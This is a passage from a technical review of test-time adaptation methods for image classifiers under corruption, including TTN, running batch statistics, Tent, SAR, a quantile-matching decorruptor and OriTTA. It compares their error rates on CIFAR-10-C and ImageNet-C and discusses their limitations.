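TTN has the lowest error down to batches of four images. With a single image, the 2020 formula has a lower error than TTN, and TTN's error on CIFAR-100-C is 11 points higher than with no adaptation. TTN gives the statistics of one image the same weight as those of 200, whereas the 2020 formula lowers the weight for a single image to about 6%. Multiplying all of TTN's weights by 0.4 reduced the single-image error on CIFAR-10-C to 15.2%, but raised the error with batches of 200 from 11.7% to 13.2%.

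On ImageNet-C, TTN beat both alternatives at every batch size, though its error rose from 72.2% with batches of 64 to 88.5% with a batch size of one. Lim and colleagues report 93.3% error for the unadapted ResNet-50, while other studies report 82%, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

TTN reduces the harm from class order but doesn't remove it. When the CIFAR-10-C images arrived sorted by class in batches of 200, the error was 77.6% with batch statistics, 35.8% with TTN and 18.3% without adaptation.

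### A running average that depends on the batch size

Su, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that small batches fail mainly because they contain too few classes. Two CIFAR-10 images can show at most two of the ten classes, so their statistics reflect both those classes and the corruption. The remedy is a running average over past batches, as in DELTA, with a longer memory for smaller batches. If each new batch of four gets a weight of 0.1, the average covers roughly the last 84 images.

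A running average adds both more images and more classes, so we can't tell from its success which of the two matters. DELTA's tests are better evidence for the role of classes, because changing only the order of the images made a large difference.

The method then blends the running average with the training statistics, layer by layer, and requires no labels or extra training. It relies more on the training statistics in layers where the two differ most. Schneider and colleagues reasoned the opposite way, treating a large shift as a reason to drop the training statistics. Adding the blend lowered the single-image error on ImageNet-C from 84.7% to 68.8%, so some blending helps. Su and colleagues justify their rule on grounds of stability, but they didn't test the opposite rule.

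The next table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C for a 28-layer network whose error without adaptation is 43.5%. The constant blend gives the test batch the same small weight at every batch size.

| Images per batch | Corruptions | Batch statistics | Constant blend | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | one at a time | 20.4% | 30.6% | 20.2% |
| 4 | one at a time | 31.6% | 31.9% | 21.5% |
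| 1 | one at a time | 89.8% | 34.5% | 21.1% |
| 200 | mixed | 33.8% | 39.9% | 34.2% |
| 4 | mixed | 40.7% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| 1 | mixed | 89.8% | 34.5% | 37.3% |

With the running average, batch size hardly matters when the corruptions arrive one at a time. When they are mixed, the running average does worse on single images than the constant blend, because it pools statistics from images with different corruptions. The constant blend improves as mixed batches get smaller, because a smaller batch contains fewer kinds of corruption. A single image has only one, so the constant blend's error with one image is 34.5% whether or not the corruptions are mixed.

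The advantage doesn't carry over to ImageNet-C, where the method's error was 64.2% with 64 images and 68.8% with one, compared with 63.4% and 68.9% for the constant blend. Su and colleagues also assume that images arrive in random order, which they name as a limitation.

### Batch, group and layer normalization under three conditions

A more radical solution is to use a network that doesn't need batch statistics. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) compared a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, a ResNet-50 with group normalization, and a vision transformer with layer normalization. They ran Tent on all three networks and their own method, SAR, on the two without batch normalization.

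They used ImageNet-C at severity 5 under three conditions. The first was a single stream of 750,000 images with all 15 corruptions mixed. In the other two, they tested each corruption separately, with one image per batch in the second condition and the images sorted by class in the third. The table gives accuracy.

| Method and condition | ResNet-50, batch norm | ResNet-50, group norm | Transformer, layer norm |
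|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent, mixed corruptions | 2.3% | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| Tent, one image per batch | 0.1% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Tent, sorted by class | 2.1% | 22.0% | 47.3% |
| SAR, mixed corruptions | not tested | 38.3% | 57.1% |
| SAR, one image per batch | not tested | 34.5% | 56.3% |
| SAR, sorted by class | not tested | 37.2% | 58.0% |

With batch normalization, Tent's accuracy was close to chance under all three conditions. Without it, accuracy was much higher, though the network with group normalization still scored below its unadapted accuracy each time. The transformer gained about 17 points with single images and with sorted classes, but lost 13 on mixed corruptions. The mixed stream was also 15 times as long as each single-image stream and 7.5 times as long as each sorted one, so errors had more time to build up.

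The transformer differs from the other two networks in its whole architecture, so its results can't be credited to layer normalization alone. Comparing the two ResNets is fairer, and the comparison doesn't always favour group normalization. On mixed corruptions at severity 3, Tent raised the accuracy of the ResNet with batch normalization from 39.7% to 41.1% but lowered that of the ResNet with group normalization from 54.0% to 33.1%. The transformer's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.2%.

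### Why the networks still collapsed, and how SAR responds

A small, mixed or imbalanced batch can't distort the statistics used by group or layer normalization. But entropy minimization still changes the affine parameters, so it can make the network give the same confident answer for every image.

Niu and colleagues observed this in the group-normalized ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the gradient's size stayed within a stable range and the network adapted well. At severity 5, the gradient suddenly grew as the predictions began to merge into one class, then fell almost to zero. This suggested that a few images with very large gradients were causing the collapse.

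SAR skips uncertain images with EATA's entropy filter, because images with large gradients often have high entropy. No single threshold on gradient size works, since typical sizes differ between networks and corruptions, whereas entropy has a fixed range for a given number of classes.

Some confident images also have large gradients and pass the filter. To limit the damage they can do, SAR looks for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the parameters hardly change the entropy. Suppose a bad update moves a parameter by 0.1. If the loss rises as $50d^2$ with the distance $d$ from the minimum, this adds 0.5, but if it rises as $0.5d^2$, it adds only 0.005. SAR minimizes the worst entropy within a distance $\rho$ of the current parameters $\Theta$:

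$$\min_{\Theta}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;E(x;\Theta+\epsilon).$$

SAR computes the gradient of the entropy, moves the parameters a distance of 0.05 in the direction that raises the entropy fastest, and computes the gradient again there. It then uses this second gradient to update the original parameters. As a last resort, SAR restores the original network when a running average of the entropy falls too low.

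On images sorted by class, the filter raised the accuracy of the group-normalized network from 24.6% to 31.7%, and the search for flat minima raised it to 37.0%. Most of the second gain came from preventing collapse on a few corruptions, such as fog, where accuracy rose from 2.4% to 49.3%. For the transformer, the two steps together raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.5%, and resets added another 3.7 points by recovering accuracy on snow and frost.

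SAR doesn't prevent every failure. With group normalization and sorted classes, its accuracy on elastic distortion was 7.1%, compared with 18.7% without adaptation. It also can't repair bad batch statistics. When Su and colleagues ran SAR on a network with batch normalization, its error on CIFAR-10-C was 31.4% with batches of four and 89.8% with single images, almost the same as with re-estimation alone.

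### What remains of the problem for transformers

Most vision transformers use layer normalization, so they have no stored statistics to re-estimate. Methods for adapting them learn from a series of images and apply what they learned to the next ones. This works best if the next images have similar corruption to the earlier ones, and some methods also need images from a variety of classes.

In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of class order by adapting a transformer to the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in sequence, one image at a time. ETA, the version of EATA without the penalty, scored 59.9% on shuffled images but only 9.1% when each class arrived in one block. SAR's score fell from 59.2% to 50.4%, while Tent's stayed at about 48%. The transformer's normalization can't explain these drops, because it treats every image separately.

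The decorruptor in *Matching High-Dimensional Geometric Quantiles for Test-Time Adaptation of Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, from January 2026, cleans the images before the unchanged classifier receives them. To compare the features of test and training images, the method takes a point $z$ among them and averages the unit vectors that point to $z$ from every sample $X$:

$$U(z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{z-X}{\|z-X\|}\right].$$

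In one dimension, $U(z)$ is the share of samples below $z$ minus the share above it. If 70% are below and 30% above, $U(z)$ is 0.4. The decorruptor learns to make $U$ match between test and training images at many chosen points.

The tests used a ResNet-18 and three small transformers on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C. Each test used one fixed corruption at severity 5, with batch sizes from 128 to 512. Average accuracy rose for every network on every dataset. The best transformer improved from 80.3% to 88.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 58.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100-C. But all four networks lost accuracy on the contrast corruption of CIFAR-100-C, and one fell from 40.0% to 22.8%.

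This method works with any architecture, but it keeps the assumptions of the original benchmarks. One decorruptor has to suit all the test images, and it trains on them over several passes, so they must be available together. The supporting proof pairs each corrupted image with a clean original, so both sets have the same mix of classes. If the test images were mostly cats, matching the two distributions would push some cats towards the features of other classes.

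### Adapting to one image at a time

The safest way to adapt to single images is to reset the model after each one. MEMO does this, and with it the transformer scored 39.1% under all three of Niu and colleagues' conditions. But MEMO can't learn from earlier images, and with the group-normalized ResNet-50 it took nearly 500 times as long as SAR.

Later methods such as DeYO (2024), ReCAP (2025) and SaTeen (2026) keep what they learn and refine the choice of images for the updates. Hwang and colleagues' method, OriTTA, from October 2026, takes its targets from the trained network instead of the test stream. Corruption moves an image's features, but the final layer is frozen, so the region it assigns to each class stays where it was. OriTTA uses this as follows:

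1. Before deployment, it generates one artificial image per class by adjusting the pixels until the network is confident of that class.
2. It uses these images and the final layer's weights to find a central point where the class scores are nearly equal, and a target point for each class around it.
3. For each test image, it updates the affine parameters only if the features lie near the target for the predicted class.
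4. It stores one recent image per predicted class and regularly pulls their features back to their targets, so that the network doesn't forget classes missing from the stream.
5. Every 200 images it classifies the stored images again. If more than a quarter get the same label, it restores the original network.

In the last step, a long run of one class doesn't count as collapse, because the memory holds an image for every class whatever the stream contains.

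Hwang and colleagues tested OriTTA with one image per batch on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C at severity 5, using four networks. They ran the corruptions one after another, with and without a reset in between, and with the classes either shuffled or in blocks. OriTTA had the highest average accuracy of the seven methods in all 16 combinations. These are the results for ImageNet-C with shuffled classes:

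| Method | ResNet-50 (group norm), resets | ResNet-50 (group norm), no resets | Transformer, resets | Transformer, no resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 1.3% | 51.0% | 47.9% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 12.7% | 57.8% | 59.2% |
| ETA | 38.2% | 27.3% | 62.2% | 59.9% |
| ReCAP | 46.9% | 13.9% | 65.0% | 61.4% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 40.8% | 65.6% | 62.9% |

OriTTA's lead is large on the ResNet-50 without resets and about one point on the transformer. Hwang and colleagues chose OriTTA's settings on this ResNet-50, which may inflate its results in the first two columns, though they used the same settings for the other networks.

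Averages can hide how unreliable some of these methods are. Across 100 runs on fog with the ResNet-50, each with a different image order, accuracy fell below 5% in 66% of runs for DeYO, 62% for SaTeen and 33% for ReCAP. It never fell that low for OriTTA, SAR or ETA.

Hwang and colleagues also replaced SAR's collapse check with the new one. On the ResNet-50, with classes in blocks and no resets between corruptions, SAR's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.5%. Part of that gain may come from the new reset, which restored the original network. SAR's own reset restored the network as it was at the start of the current corruption, when it was already damaged.

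The comparison leaves out running statistics, which are a strong alternative. On CIFAR-10-C, with shuffled images arriving one at a time and the corruptions applied in sequence, OriTTA scored 73.7% with a 28-layer network that keeps its training statistics. Su and colleagues' running average reached about 79% with the same type of network and no gradient steps. OriTTA's advantage should be clearer when classes arrive in blocks, because a running average would drift towards the current class, while OriTTA still scored 66.0%. OriTTA's main tests include only artificial corruptions and never mix them within a stream.
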